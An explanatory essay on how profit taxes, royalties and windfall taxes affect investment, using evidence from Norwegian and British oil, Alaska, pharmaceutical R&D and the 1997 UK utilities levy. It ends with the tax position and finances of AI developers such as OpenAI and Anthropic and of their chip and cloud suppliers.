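Each percentage point of profit tax has a small effect, but profit taxes usually change by more points than royalties do. The average change was about 14 points, enough to reduce exploration by about 12 per cent. This is similar to the effect of the average royalty change, which would reduce exploration by about 14 per cent based on the 2022 estimate.

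A percentage point of profit tax also raises less money than a point of royalty. If costs are half of a company's revenue, the government needs two points of profit tax to collect as much as one point of royalty. Those two points would reduce exploration by 1.9 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for the royalty, but the difference is within the margin of error. The estimates suggest, but don't prove, that a profit tax reduces exploration less than a royalty that raises the same revenue.

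For discoveries, the estimate is close to zero but imprecise. A 14-point increase could have reduced discoveries by 14 per cent or raised them by 21 per cent, so the estimate is not evidence that there was no effect.

The profit tax category also includes very different taxes. Some governments refund losses in cash, while others make companies wait years for a deduction. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a well-designed tax. The 2026 version omits the estimates for this reason, noting that the details of a profit tax can greatly change its effect. A close study of one country's tax is more informative.

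### Norway's refunds

Norway has taxed petroleum profits at a total rate of 78 per cent since 1992. *The petroleum tax system*, a page on the government-run website Norskpetroleum, describes the present rules. A company pays ordinary corporate tax at 22 per cent, then a special tax of 71.8 per cent on the profit left after that, which brings the total to 78 per cent.

Since 2022 the special tax has been a cash-flow tax, and the government refunds the tax value of any loss the following year. Under the ordinary tax, companies instead spread deductions over six years and, according to EY (2021), carry losses forward without interest. Because the ordinary tax is deductible from the special tax, these delays affect only 6.2 of the 78 percentage points.

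Even this small part matters at such a high tax rate. The earlier project, which costs £100 and brings in £115 a year later, would be worth £1.0 to a company with other profits if it could deduct everything at once. Spreading the ordinary deductions over six years costs about £1.3 at a 10 per cent discount rate, so the project becomes slightly unprofitable. At a 3 per cent rate, suitable for a deduction the company is certain to receive, the delay costs only £0.4. *Taxation and investment decisions* (Davis and Lund, 2018) describes Norway's long effort to make future deductions safe, which supports using the lower rate.

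A company with large profits gets more tax relief in Britain, where investing £100 saves it £84.25 in tax, than in Norway, where it saves at most £78. A company without profits is much better off in Norway, which pays it £71.80 the next year. In Britain it gets nothing until it has income.

Norway began refunding losses on exploration in 2005. Since 2002, companies without profits had been able to carry losses forward with interest, as Davis and Lund explain, so the refund mainly gave them the money sooner and added little to the present value of their deductions. A company could claim 78 per cent of its exploration costs the following year, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Fact box 2.1 Measures to increase exploration*.

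Ahlvik and Harding (2025), in *Resource Investments and the Timing of Tax Deductions*, compared companies in Norway and the UK from 1995 to 2015 and found that the refunds raised exploration investment by 63 per cent and the number of discoveries by 23 per cent. The companies most likely to be short of money responded most, as Zwick and Mahon found in the United States. The extra projects were profitable on average.

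This is the most direct evidence that a tax's treatment of costs can matter more than its rate, because the rate stayed at 78 per cent throughout. According to the cross-country estimates, a government would have to cut a royalty by about 19 percentage points to raise exploration as much. But the study covers only one reform, so other changes in either country around 2005 could have affected the result.

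### The relief of 2020

When the pandemic cut demand for oil, Norway made its tax on oil companies much more generous. From June 2020, companies could immediately deduct investment from the profits subject to the special tax, whose rate was then 56 per cent. They could also deduct an extra 24 per cent of the cost, known as the uplift. The relief covered spending in 2020 and 2021, and later spending on new developments if companies submitted their plans by the end of 2022 and the government approved them by the end of 2023.

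Norway's Green Party and a private citizen complained that Norway's temporary petroleum tax changes were unlawful state aid. They calculated that the state would bear 91.44 per cent of the cost of an investment but take only 78 per cent of the profit. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Temporary amendments to the PTA (complaints)* (2022) rejected the complaints, finding no state aid. Whether the tax was state aid is a narrower question than whether it was neutral.

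The complainants were right about neutrality. Even with the ordinary tax deductions spread over six years, a company with other profits could break even on a £100 project that brought in only £65 a year later. The state's share of the cost was almost the same as the 91.25 per cent that Britain offered in May 2022.

Companies responded to the deadline. Statistics Norway's *Clear growth in petroleum investment in 2024* attributes strong investment growth in 2023 and 2024 to the many developments that began at the end of 2022. Investment reached a record 273 billion kroner in 2025, about $29 billion, according to Offshore Engineer's *Offshore Norway* (2026). In August 2026, companies expected to spend 227 billion in 2027, as many of these projects neared completion. Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Oil and Gas Spending Outlook Shifts Toward 2027* (2026) reports that they have since raised that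 estimate.

The rush before the deadline shows that the relief affected when companies invested, but not how many of the projects would never have gone ahead without it. High prices also encouraged spending on existing fields in 2023 and 2024. Part of the later growth came from higher costs and a change in exchange rates, according to Statistics Norway's *Higher estimates for oil investments in 2026*.

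### Why Norway and Britain differ

Oil and gas companies invested about five times as much in Norway as in Britain in 2025, although both countries taxed their profits at 78 per cent. Norway has more left to find and develop. By the end of 2022, companies had produced only about half of its estimated oil and gas, according to the legal guide *Oil and Gas in Norway*, while Britain's output had been falling for two decades. Exploration in Britain was declining even when the tax rate there was 40 per cent.

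Geology will limit Norway's output too. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Production outpaces resource growth on the NCS* (2026) warns that production may fall steeply after 2030 without significant discoveries.

Norway's tax rate has been far more stable than Britain's, which started at 40 per cent and kept rising. On this point, the theory of cash-flow taxes favours Norway. Oil companies' tax payments in Norway rose from 295 billion kroner in 2021 to 884 billion in 2022, according to the Norwegian Tax Administration, without a new levy on their profits. The permanent rate was already 78 per cent, so the government collected most of the windfall automatically.

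The deductions have been less stable than the rate. Norway reduced the uplift in 2013, 2016 and 2017. The first cut prompted Statoil, the state-controlled company now called Equinor, to say it would rethink its Johan Castberg project. But The Arctic Institute points out that the company was also unsure how much oil the field held. Statoil later went ahead with the project.

Norway cut the temporary uplift to 12.4 per cent for spending from January 2023, even on projects that companies had planned under the more generous rules. The Norwegian Government's *The National Budget 2023* presented this as a compromise between neutrality and predictability, given very high prices. The state's share of the cost of these projects fell to about 87 per cent, which was still more than its share of the profit. Norway had reduced a subsidy, whereas Britain's rate increases also applied to income from investments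 that companies had already made.

Geology probably explains most of the lasting difference in investment between Norway and Britain, and the temporary tax relief explains much of Norway's recent boom. The effect of stable rules is harder to estimate, because Norway also kept offering exploration licences when Britain stopped, and a comparison of two countries can't separate these influences.

### Alaska's price-linked tax

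Alaska tried a tax whose rate rose with companies' profit per barrel. It had previously taxed revenue, at a rate that fell as wells became less productive, and by 2005 the effective rate at Kuparuk, one of its main fields, was below 1 per cent. The state switched to a tax on profit in 2006. In 2007, under Governor Sarah Palin, it raised that tax sharply with a law called Alaska's Clear and Equitable Share (ACES).

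*ACES high or low?*, by Reimer, Guettabi and Tanaka, describes how the tax worked. The rate was 25 per cent when a barrel's net value, its price minus costs, was $30 or less. It rose by 0.4 points for each further dollar up to $92.50 and more slowly after that, to a maximum of 75 per cent. Because the higher rate applied to the whole net value, the tax on each additional dollar was much higher than the headline rate. At a net value of $60, the rate was 37 per cent and the tax was $22.20. At $80, the rate was 45 per cent and the tax was $36, so the company kept only $6.20 of the extra $20.

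The same arithmetic made deductions valuable, because spending that lowered the net value from $80 to $79 cut the tax by 77 cents. Alaska also gave credits for exploration and investment. The state therefore bore most of the cost of new projects when prices were high. When prices were low, a minimum tax limited the state's share of the cost, as the Alaska Policy Forum (2020), an advocacy group, explains.

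With oil at $100, ACES more than tripled the tax on much of the oil already in production. In *Short-run impacts of a severance tax change*, Reimer, Guettabi and Tanaka (2017) estimated what would have happened without the increase by building a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other oil and gas states that had closely matched Alaska before 2007. They found that after the increase there was no discernible difference between the real and synthetic Alaska in output, wells drilled, employment or the size of the economy.

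This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but the study followed Alaska for only a few years. In the cross-country data, the effect of a royalty on exploration was nearly twice as large after the fifth year. Data from a single state are also too limited to detect a small change in drilling.

Alaska replaced ACES in April 2013 with a law that reduced the tax. Governor Sean Parnell had argued that output was falling because Alaska's taxes were uncompetitive, while opponents pointed to rising investment and employment under ACES. BP and ConocoPhillips announced new investments after the change, though sceptics quoted by The Arctic Institute thought the timing was political. The oil price collapsed in 2014, so simply comparing investment before and after the repeal cannot show the repeal's effect. No study comparable to the one on ACES appears to have measured that effect.

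### How the tax base and the rate interact

Norway shows that a rate of 78 per cent need not stop companies investing if the state also bears a similar share of the costs. But a high rate makes any shortfall in the relief for costs much more damaging. Suppose companies' deductions are worth only 95 per cent of what they spend, because some costs don't qualify or the relief comes late. By the earlier formula, (1 − tz)/(1 − t), a tax of 40 per cent then raises the income a project needs to break even by 3 per cent. A tax of 78 per cent raises it by 18 per cent, about as much as a royalty of 15 per cent would.

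A government can tax profit at a high rate without deterring investment only if it gets the deductions almost exactly right, including for companies that have no profits yet. The cross-country evidence that royalties harm investment is fairly strong. The evidence that a very high profit tax can be nearly harmless comes mostly from theory and from Norway, where companies could also expect large discoveries and a constant tax rate.

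## High returns as a reward for risk, and the expectation of later taxes

Norway's government pays most of the cost of a dry well and takes most of the profit from a discovery, whereas a windfall tax usually takes the profit without sharing the cost. If investors paid for many failed attempts in the hope of one large success, some of the profit on the success is quasi-rent, and taxing it will reduce the number of attempts. In *Windfall Profits Tax Wrong for American Energy*, Muresianu makes this argument about oil, where more than 100 companies went bankrupt during the pandemic. The argument is stronger for drug research, where most projects fail.

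### One success and nine failures

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a drug that has a one-in-ten chance of working. One year later, the drug brings in $1,150 million if it works and nothing if it fails. The expected income is $115 million, so if investors require a 10 per cent return, the attempt has a net present value of $4.5 million, the same as the earlier $100 million project. But anyone who looks only at a successful drug sees a profit of $1,050 million on an outlay of $100 million. Nearly all of that profit is quasi-rent, because no company would have started without the hope of earning it.

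A 50 per cent cash-flow tax that refunded losses would halve the attempt's value to $2.3 million, and the company would still go ahead. A 50 per cent tax on the profits of successful drugs, with no relief for failures, would take $525 million from each success. The company would then expect to keep $62.5 million per attempt, far less than the $110 million its investors need. Even a 5 per cent tax of this kind would stop the attempt, because it would take $52.5 million from each success, or an average of $5.25 million per attempt, which is more than the expected rent of $5 million.

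A large company that made ten such attempts could deduct the cost of the nine failures from the income from the tenth, but a start-up with one drug could not. Exempting a normal return doesn't solve the problem if the government applies the exemption to each drug separately. With a 10 per cent exemption, $1,040 million of the successful drug's income would count as excess, even though the ten attempts together would return only 15 per cent.

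### How much of the profit on drugs is rent

Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*, estimated what drugs are worth from how companies' share prices moved when the companies announced a new drug candidate or an approval. They rely mainly on small companies, whose share price often depends on a single drug. In the May 2026 version of the study, an approved drug from a small company is worth $2.16 billion in gross profit, but only 6.6 per cent of candidates win approval. A new candidate has an expected gross profit of $88 million and an expected development cost of $38 million, after allowing for failures and years of waiting.

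The remaining $50 million looks like rent. On these figures, a government could take up to 57 per cent of the gross profit on approved drugs, with no relief for failures, before the average candidate stopped being worth developing. The limit would be about 18 per cent for cancer drugs and 15 per cent for rare-disease drugs. Rare-disease drugs could bear the lowest rate, even though an approved one is worth $7.1 billion, more than three times the average, because development costs use up 85 per cent of their expected gross profit. Candidates with below-average prospects would stop being worth developing at even lower rates.

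Even the $50 million may include some quasi-rent, because companies often announce a candidate only after spending money to find it. *A New Look at the Returns and Risks to Pharmaceutical R&D*, an older study of 100 drugs introduced in the United States in the 1970s, found that the average return on research was about 9 per cent, the same as the industry's cost of capital. This suggests that there was little rent to tax. Only the 30 best-selling drugs covered the average cost of research. Returns were much higher for drugs introduced late in the decade, so the amount of rent in the industry can change within a few years.

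The same question arises over the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. This works much like a tax on successes. *IRA price reductions to have little impact on future innovation, analysis finds* (Myshko, 2026) reports that the affected drugs had already earned 2.3 to 4.4 times the amount needed to cover the average development cost and a normal return. This is weaker evidence of rent than it looks, because the law selects the biggest successes. If three drugs in ten each earn three times the average cost and the other seven each earn a seventh of it, the ten together only break even.

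The effect of lower returns on the number of new drugs takes a long time to appear. In the Congressional Budget Office's model, described in *CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development* (Adams, 2021), a company enters each phase of clinical trials only if the expected returns exceed the expected costs. Cutting the returns on the most profitable fifth of drugs by 15 to 25 per cent reduces the number of new drugs by 0.5 per cent a year in the first decade and 8 per cent in the third. The early effect is small because companies have already made the main decisions about drugs that are close to approval.

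These are simulations, and the measurements such forecasts rely on, of how innovation responds to revenue, vary widely. The review *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* concludes that a 10 per cent fall in expected US revenue reduces drug innovation by 2.5 to 15 per cent in the long run.

Early evidence on the 2022 law is mixed. *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), a brief from the industry-backed National Pharmaceutical Council, links the law to a fall in company-funded trials of drugs already on the market. Government-funded trials did not fall. That comparison helps rule out causes that affected all trials, but not the rise in interest rates after 2022, which would have affected companies more. *The Inflation Reduction Act’s Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* cites testimony by Rena Conti, an academic, that there was little evidence of a meaningful fall in venture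 capital for new drugs. The CBO expected the law to reduce the number of new drugs by about two in its first decade, five in the second and eight in the third, so a few years of data could hardly confirm or refute its forecast.

### Why a promise of low taxes may not be believed

Even a tax that treats failures fairly can deter investment if, as King warned, companies don't trust the government to keep the rate. A two-period game shows why. In the first year, a company decides whether to spend $100 million on a project that is certain to bring in $115 million a year later. It could earn $110 million by investing the money elsewhere, so the project's rent is $5 million. The government has promised to take only half of that rent. In the second year, the government decides whether to keep its promise or take everything. The table shows what each side gains in the second year, with the company's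 gain measured against the $110 million.

| | Company's gain ($ million) | Government's revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not invest | 0 | 0 |
| Company invests, government keeps its promise | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| Company invests, government takes everything | −110 | 115 |

Once the company has spent its money, the government can collect $112.5 million more by breaking its promise, and the project will bring in the same income either way. A government that wants only revenue will therefore take everything. The company foresees this and doesn't invest, so both sides get nothing, although each would have gained $2.5 million from a promise the government could not break.

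The company will refuse to invest if it sees more than about a 2 per cent chance that the government will take everything. If it instead fears an extra tax of $20 million, it will refuse once the chance of that tax exceeds one in eight. Companies can accept a higher risk of later taxes on projects with more rent.

In reality governments deal with investors repeatedly, and one that breaks its promise may lose later investment. Suppose a similar project comes along every year and the government discounts future revenue at 10 per cent a year. The $2.5 million a year it would collect by keeping its promise is then worth $25 million today, much less than the $112.5 million it could gain by breaking it, so concern for future tax revenue alone would not stop it. But if each project also brought the country $10 million in other benefits, such as income tax from its workers, the future projects would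 be worth $125 million, and the government would do better to keep its promise. Reputation therefore protects investors best where a government expects many more projects like theirs, and poorly where an industry is running down or a government facing an election cares little about revenue ten years away.

Drug companies have to trust governments for a long time. Aryal and colleagues list dimethyl fumarate, a multiple sclerosis drug that Biogen announced in November 2003 and US regulators approved in March 2013. Three presidential elections took place in between, and most of the drug's income was still to come.

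### One-off taxes, advance rules and refunds

One possible answer is to tax only past profits and promise not to do it again. Chennells, in *The windfall tax*, concludes that such a tax should be efficient if companies believe the promise. Companies in Britain have some reason to doubt it. Abdul-Salam notes that the country imposed a one-off tax on certain bank deposits in the 1980s and another on privatised utilities in 1997, before the levy on oil and gas that ministers have since extended repeatedly. Because each tax fell on a different industry, each of the first two could be described as one-off, but an investor in any unusually profitable British industry might still expect a similar tax.

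A government can instead announce a permanent rule, as Norway did, though a later parliament could still change it. Advance notice doesn't help if the rule taxes only successes. The company whose drug had a one-in-ten chance of success would refuse to start under a 5 per cent tax, no matter how early it learned of the tax.

Refunds for losses address that problem directly and also make distrust less damaging. Under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, the company's expected gain is still $2.5 million, as in the game, but it has only half as much money at risk. It will therefore go ahead unless it thinks the chance that the government will take everything is above 4.3 per cent, about twice the earlier limit.

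The risk to the government is greater. For ten of the drug attempts, it would pay out $500 million and collect $575 million from the one success. If the successful company moved its patent abroad before the income arrived, the government could lose the whole $500 million.

### Britain's 1997 tax on privatised utilities

Britain's Labour government introduced a tax on past gains soon after winning the May 1997 election. Gordon Brown, the chancellor, called it "new and one-off" in his July budget, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan*. Labour had promised the tax before the election, so companies had some warning.

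Under the *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997*, companies paid 23 per cent of their windfall from privatisation. The Independent's *Budget '97* (1997) explains that the windfall was the difference between the government's sale price for the company and a value based on its average profits over up to four years after the sale. If investors bought a company for £1 billion and it then earned £200 million a year, it was valued at nine times its profits, or £1.8 billion. The tax was 23 per cent of the £800 million difference, or £184 million. For most of the companies, the years that counted had ended before the election, so nothing they did after it could change their bills.

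The sale price also gave the government a record of what investors had paid for the profits they expected, which tax authorities usually lack. The record was imperfect because ministers had set many of the prices themselves, perhaps too low. Some of the later profit also came from cutting costs, which takes effort and is not simply luck. Another flaw, Chennells points out, is that the tax fell on companies, not on the shareholders who had made the gains. Someone who bought shares at privatisation and sold them at a profit before 1997 paid none of the tax, while whoever bought them at the higher price bore part of it.

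Ministers intended the tax to raise £5.2 billion, including £2.1 billion from electricity companies. It raised £2.6 billion in 1997–98, and ministers expected the same from the final instalment a year later, according to Hansard's *Windfall Levy*. British Gas's two successor companies owed £704 million between them.

No published study appears to have measured what happened to the companies' investment afterwards. A researcher could compare the privatised water companies' later spending with that of water companies that had always been private, which were exempt from the tax, as a minister explained in Hansard (1997). The result would be weak evidence about drug research, however, because regulators controlled the utilities' prices and so influenced how much they could earn on new investment. Regulation could also cost a company more than the tax. BG, one of the British Gas successors, owed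 £513 million in windfall tax, but a fortnight earlier it had lost its fight against price cuts that would reduce its revenue by £380 million a year, and so cost it more than the tax within a year and a half.

### What ordinary company taxes do to research

The evidence on ordinary taxes on company profits is much better. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) linked state and federal tax rates to the patents of 1.74 million American inventors between 1940 and 2000. They compared states whose taxes changed at different times, and allowed three years for a tax change to affect patents. Because states may change their taxes in response to the local economy, the economists also made estimates using only the part of each state's change in total tax burden that came from federal reforms.

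Mukherjee, Singh and Zaldokas (2017), in *Do corporate taxes hinder innovation?*, looked at listed companies after changes in state taxes between 1990 and 2006. There were 32 increases, averaging 1.09 percentage points, and 51 cuts. Their strictest test compared companies in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which shared a local economy but had different tax rates.

German municipalities set their own rates for a local tax on business profits. *Profit Taxation, R&D Spending, and Innovation* (Lichter, Löffler and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10,000 changes in these rates to measure the effect on research and development (R&D). The German figures below come from the study's 2022 version, which used about 7,300 changes.

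| | Tax increase | Effect on patents | Effect on R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues, whole states | 1 point | −2.4% to −5.2% | not measured |
| Akcigit and colleagues, individual inventors at companies | 1 point | −0.9% | not measured |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, companies | about 1.1 points | −5% | −4.3% |
| Lichter and colleagues, German business sites | 1 point | about −4% | about −8% |

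The Akcigit figures come from applying the study's elasticities at the average combined tax rate of 46 per cent, which leaves a company 54 cents of each dollar of profit. A one-point rise in the tax rate therefore reduces what the company keeps by 1.85 per cent. The elasticity for a whole state is between 1.3 and 2.8, so patents fall by 2.4 to 5.2 per cent. The results for Mukherjee and colleagues come from a summary by their university, HKUST (2017), which also reports that new product launches fell by 5.1 per cent.

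Mukherjee and colleagues found no clear increase in innovation after tax cuts, but Atanassov and Liu, in *Can Corporate Income Tax Cuts Stimulate Innovation?*, found a significant one. In a 2015 draft, Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to their own longer list of tax changes and to their statistical method, which compares changes in patents instead of levels. Tax cuts and increases could plausibly have different effects, since a company can cancel a project at once but needs time to find good ideas and hire people to work on them. The German study also found no gain from cuts, but more than 90 per cent of the tax changes it covered were increases.

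### Research lost and research moved

Most of the fall in a state's patents came from inventors moving. Akcigit and colleagues found that a one-point rise in company tax reduces the number of company inventors in a state by about 2.3 per cent. Other states gain those inventors, so the country as a whole loses much less. Company inventors produced about 86 per cent of patents, and each produced 0.9 per cent fewer after such a rise, so if nobody moved, total patents would fall by about 0.8 per cent, or 15 to 32 per cent of the effect on a single state. A national tax could still drive some inventors abroad.

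Movement probably inflates the results of Mukherjee and colleagues too. They found that many inventors left their employers after a tax increase. If some joined companies across the border, patents fell on one side and rose on the other, so comparing the two sides would count the same research twice. But some research was probably lost, because companies also took on fewer risky projects.

Lichter and colleagues found that in Germany, each extra euro of tax revenue reduced R&D spending by about 34 cents. The loss does not seem to come from companies moving, since only 283 research sites changed municipality and including them made almost no difference. Companies cut jobs for technicians and assistants but not for scientists and engineers. Sites focused on basic research responded less than those doing applied work.

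Newer studies from Europe also find that taxes can reduce the total amount of research. Many European countries have a "patent box", a lower tax rate on income from patents, and have since tightened the conditions for using it. Weinrich (2026), in *Innovation under nexus requirements*, found that this led companies to innovate less and that the lost work did not reappear elsewhere. But Knoll et al. (2021) found that multinationals move research between countries in response to R&D tax incentives. How much research they move probably depends on whether they already have laboratories in several countries.

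A national tax change can also affect research abroad in the same direction as at home. The United States cut company taxes sharply in 2017. Dyrda, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, estimate that this raised the country's intangible capital, which includes the results of research, by 1.0 per cent. Investment also rose abroad, because a multinational can use the same knowledge in every country where it operates. If American companies had only moved research home, foreign investment should have fallen.

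This effect is far smaller than the local studies would suggest. The 2017 law lowered effective tax rates by nearly 10 percentage points, so intangible capital rose by only about 0.1 per cent for each point. The law also made it less profitable to shift income from intangible capital to tax havens, which offset some of the benefit of the lower rate. The estimate depends on a model of the world economy as well as company data. But comparisons between companies can overstate the effect on a whole economy, because companies compete for the same workers. Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy*, found that a company with the average tax cut raised its domestic investment by 20 per cent, but their model predicts that the country's capital will rise by only 7 per cent in the long run.

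Profit taxes reduce research even though companies can usually deduct much of its cost immediately. One reason is that companies rely heavily on their own cash to fund research, because lenders are reluctant to finance work that may leave nothing to sell. Weinrich identifies a shortage of internal funds as the main reason for the fall in innovation, and in Germany the companies with the least access to credit cut research most. Chen, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *When Tax Shields Shrink*, found that American companies produced fewer and less important patents after the 2017 law limited their deductions for interest. Conversely, Boller, Doyle and Suárez Serrato (2025), in *Tax Avoidance as an R&D Subsidy*, found that US multinationals spent more on research after a ruling let them deduct more of its cost at home.

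Limited tax relief for failures is another likely reason. The German tax restricted the use of past losses, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that American companies became less willing to take risks. Refunds would address both problems. There appears to be no comparable study of research under a tax on rent alone. The measured effects of ordinary taxes probably overstate the harm from a profit tax with full refunds and understate the harm from a tax that falls only on successes.

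## AI companies' profits and the proposals to tax them

Frontier AI developers, like drug companies, spend heavily on research before they know what it will earn. As of late 2026, they have little profit to tax. Most of the profit from the AI boom goes to the companies that sell them chips and computing power.

### What the developers earn and lose

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, while its operating loss rose from $8.8 billion to $20.9 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron) takes these figures from leaked audited accounts. The Financial Times verified them, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

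OpenAI's research and development cost $19.2 billion in 2025. The company would have lost $1.7 billion even without any research, because its other costs came to $14.8 billion. It paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than its entire revenue, mostly for research and for serving customers. Much of OpenAI's loss therefore appears in Microsoft's accounts as sales.

OpenAI's losses have grown in 2026. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, while the adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion in the second. The losses of those two quarters together match the loss for all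 of 2025. They exclude share-based pay, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

Anthropic's results are harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million but a net loss of $66.3 billion. Both figures come from the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss* (Rijo, 2026) examines the prospectus line by line.

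The gap comes mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and the lender may take 100 million shares instead of repayment. At $10 a share, those shares are worth as much as the loan. If the price rises to $30, the lender's claim is worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss even though it has paid nothing. Anthropic reported a very large loss because its value had risen so fast. OpenAI's 2025 accounts include a similar charge of $41.6 billion. US tax law generally gives no deduction for these charges, so they have little effect on the tax either company will owe.

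The table shows three measures of Anthropic's profit in 2026. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) minus the second-quarter figures. The adjusted figures exclude share-based pay and some charitable gifts. For the second and third quarters, they are calculated from the company's published profit margins.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
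|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Adjusted operating profit | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Net profit | −14.4 | −66.3 | −23.3 | −104.0 |

Anthropic's nine-month net loss included $94 billion from revaluing financing agreements, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing power under its long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

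Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and points out that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. A company can do this and still have an operating loss, because paying employees in shares uses no cash. Paying in shares still costs the existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months. A full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, so the company depends on investors as well as customers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

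### What their suppliers earn

NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from $36.0 billion a year earlier. Its revenue was $115.8 billion, giving it an operating margin of 67%. Some of this profit is quasi-rent on many years of chip research, but the doubling within a year looks like the kind of gain that governments have called a windfall.

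The hyperscalers also make large profits, though only partly from AI. 罗 (2026) reports in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%* that Microsoft's operating profit was $45.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of $26.2 billion after losing $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies. Its cloud business earned an operating profit of $11.1 billion, but half of Alphabet's revenue came from search and related services. A tax on the whole company's profit would fall on advertising as well as AI.

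These profits also overstate the cash available. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other capital items in the quarter, which left its cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. Its accounts spread that cost over several years, so most of it had not yet reduced the reported profit. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

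### Losses, research and pay in shares

American companies pay 21 per cent of their taxable profit in federal tax. A company that makes a loss owes nothing but gets no refund. It can carry the loss forward indefinitely, without interest, and use it to offset up to 80 per cent of a later year's taxable profit.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion of unused losses and then starts to earn $20 billion a year. In each of the first three years, it deducts $16 billion of old losses and pays tax on the other $4 billion. The tax is $840 million a year, or 4.2 per cent of its profit. In the fourth year, it uses the last $2 billion of losses and pays $3.8 billion in tax.

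A developer may therefore pay little tax for some years after it becomes profitable, but get less tax relief on its costs than an established rival. If it has to wait five years to deduct a dollar of losses, the 21 cents it saves in tax are worth only 13 cents today at a 10 per cent discount rate.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, lets companies deduct all their domestic research spending in the year they spend it. From 2022 to 2024, they had to spread the cost of that research, which included software development, over five years, starting halfway through the first, so they could deduct only a tenth of it in the year they spent it. Under those rules, a company with $12 billion of revenue, $5 billion of running costs and $10 billion of domestic research would have had a taxable profit of $6 billion and owed $1.26 billion in tax, despite losing $3 billion. Under the new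 law, it owes nothing and carries the $3 billion loss forward.

Companies could also claim the leftover deductions from 2022 to 2024 in one year or spread them over two, so some of the recent fall in technology companies' tax bills is a one-off.

Paying employees in shares also reduces taxable profit. A company can generally deduct what the shares are worth when employees receive them, even if they were worth much less when promised. If a share was worth $10 when promised and $70 when received, the company usually records a cost of $10 in its accounts but deducts $70 for tax. Fast-growing AI companies stand to gain more from this rule than most companies.

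### Expensing chips and data centres

The 2025 law also permanently restored full expensing of equipment bought after 19 January 2025. The share of the cost that companies could deduct immediately had been shrinking each year and would have reached zero in 2027. Expensing covers chips, servers and much of a data centre's power and cooling equipment. Companies generally still have to spread the cost of the building itself over 39 years.

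Suppose a cloud company earns $150 billion a year before the cost of its servers. It begins buying $100 billion of servers every year. In its accounts, the company spreads the cost of each purchase evenly over five years, but for tax it deducts the full $100 billion each year.

| Year | Profit in the accounts ($ billion) | Taxable profit ($ billion) | Tax ($ billion) | Tax as a share of profit in the accounts |
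|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 50 | 10.5 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 110 | 50 | 10.5 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 90 | 50 | 10.5 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 21.0% |

The company's tax rate looks low only while it spends more than it records as costs in its accounts. If it had stopped buying servers after the first year, it would have paid a rate of 24.2 per cent in the second, because it would have had no deductions left. A separate minimum tax of 15 per cent on the accounting profits of very large companies does little to raise the early rates, because companies may use the faster tax deductions for equipment when they calculate the minimum tax.

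Spending has risen sharply and tax bills have been very low. The table shows figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group. Ramzanali (2026) cites them in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy research centre.

| | Federal tax breaks in 2025 ($ billion) | Effective federal tax rate |
|---|---|---|
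| Microsoft | 18.7 | 2.4% |
| Alphabet | 18.4 | 7.9% |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.4% |
| Meta | 13.7 | 3.6% |
| Nvidia | 6.8 | not given |

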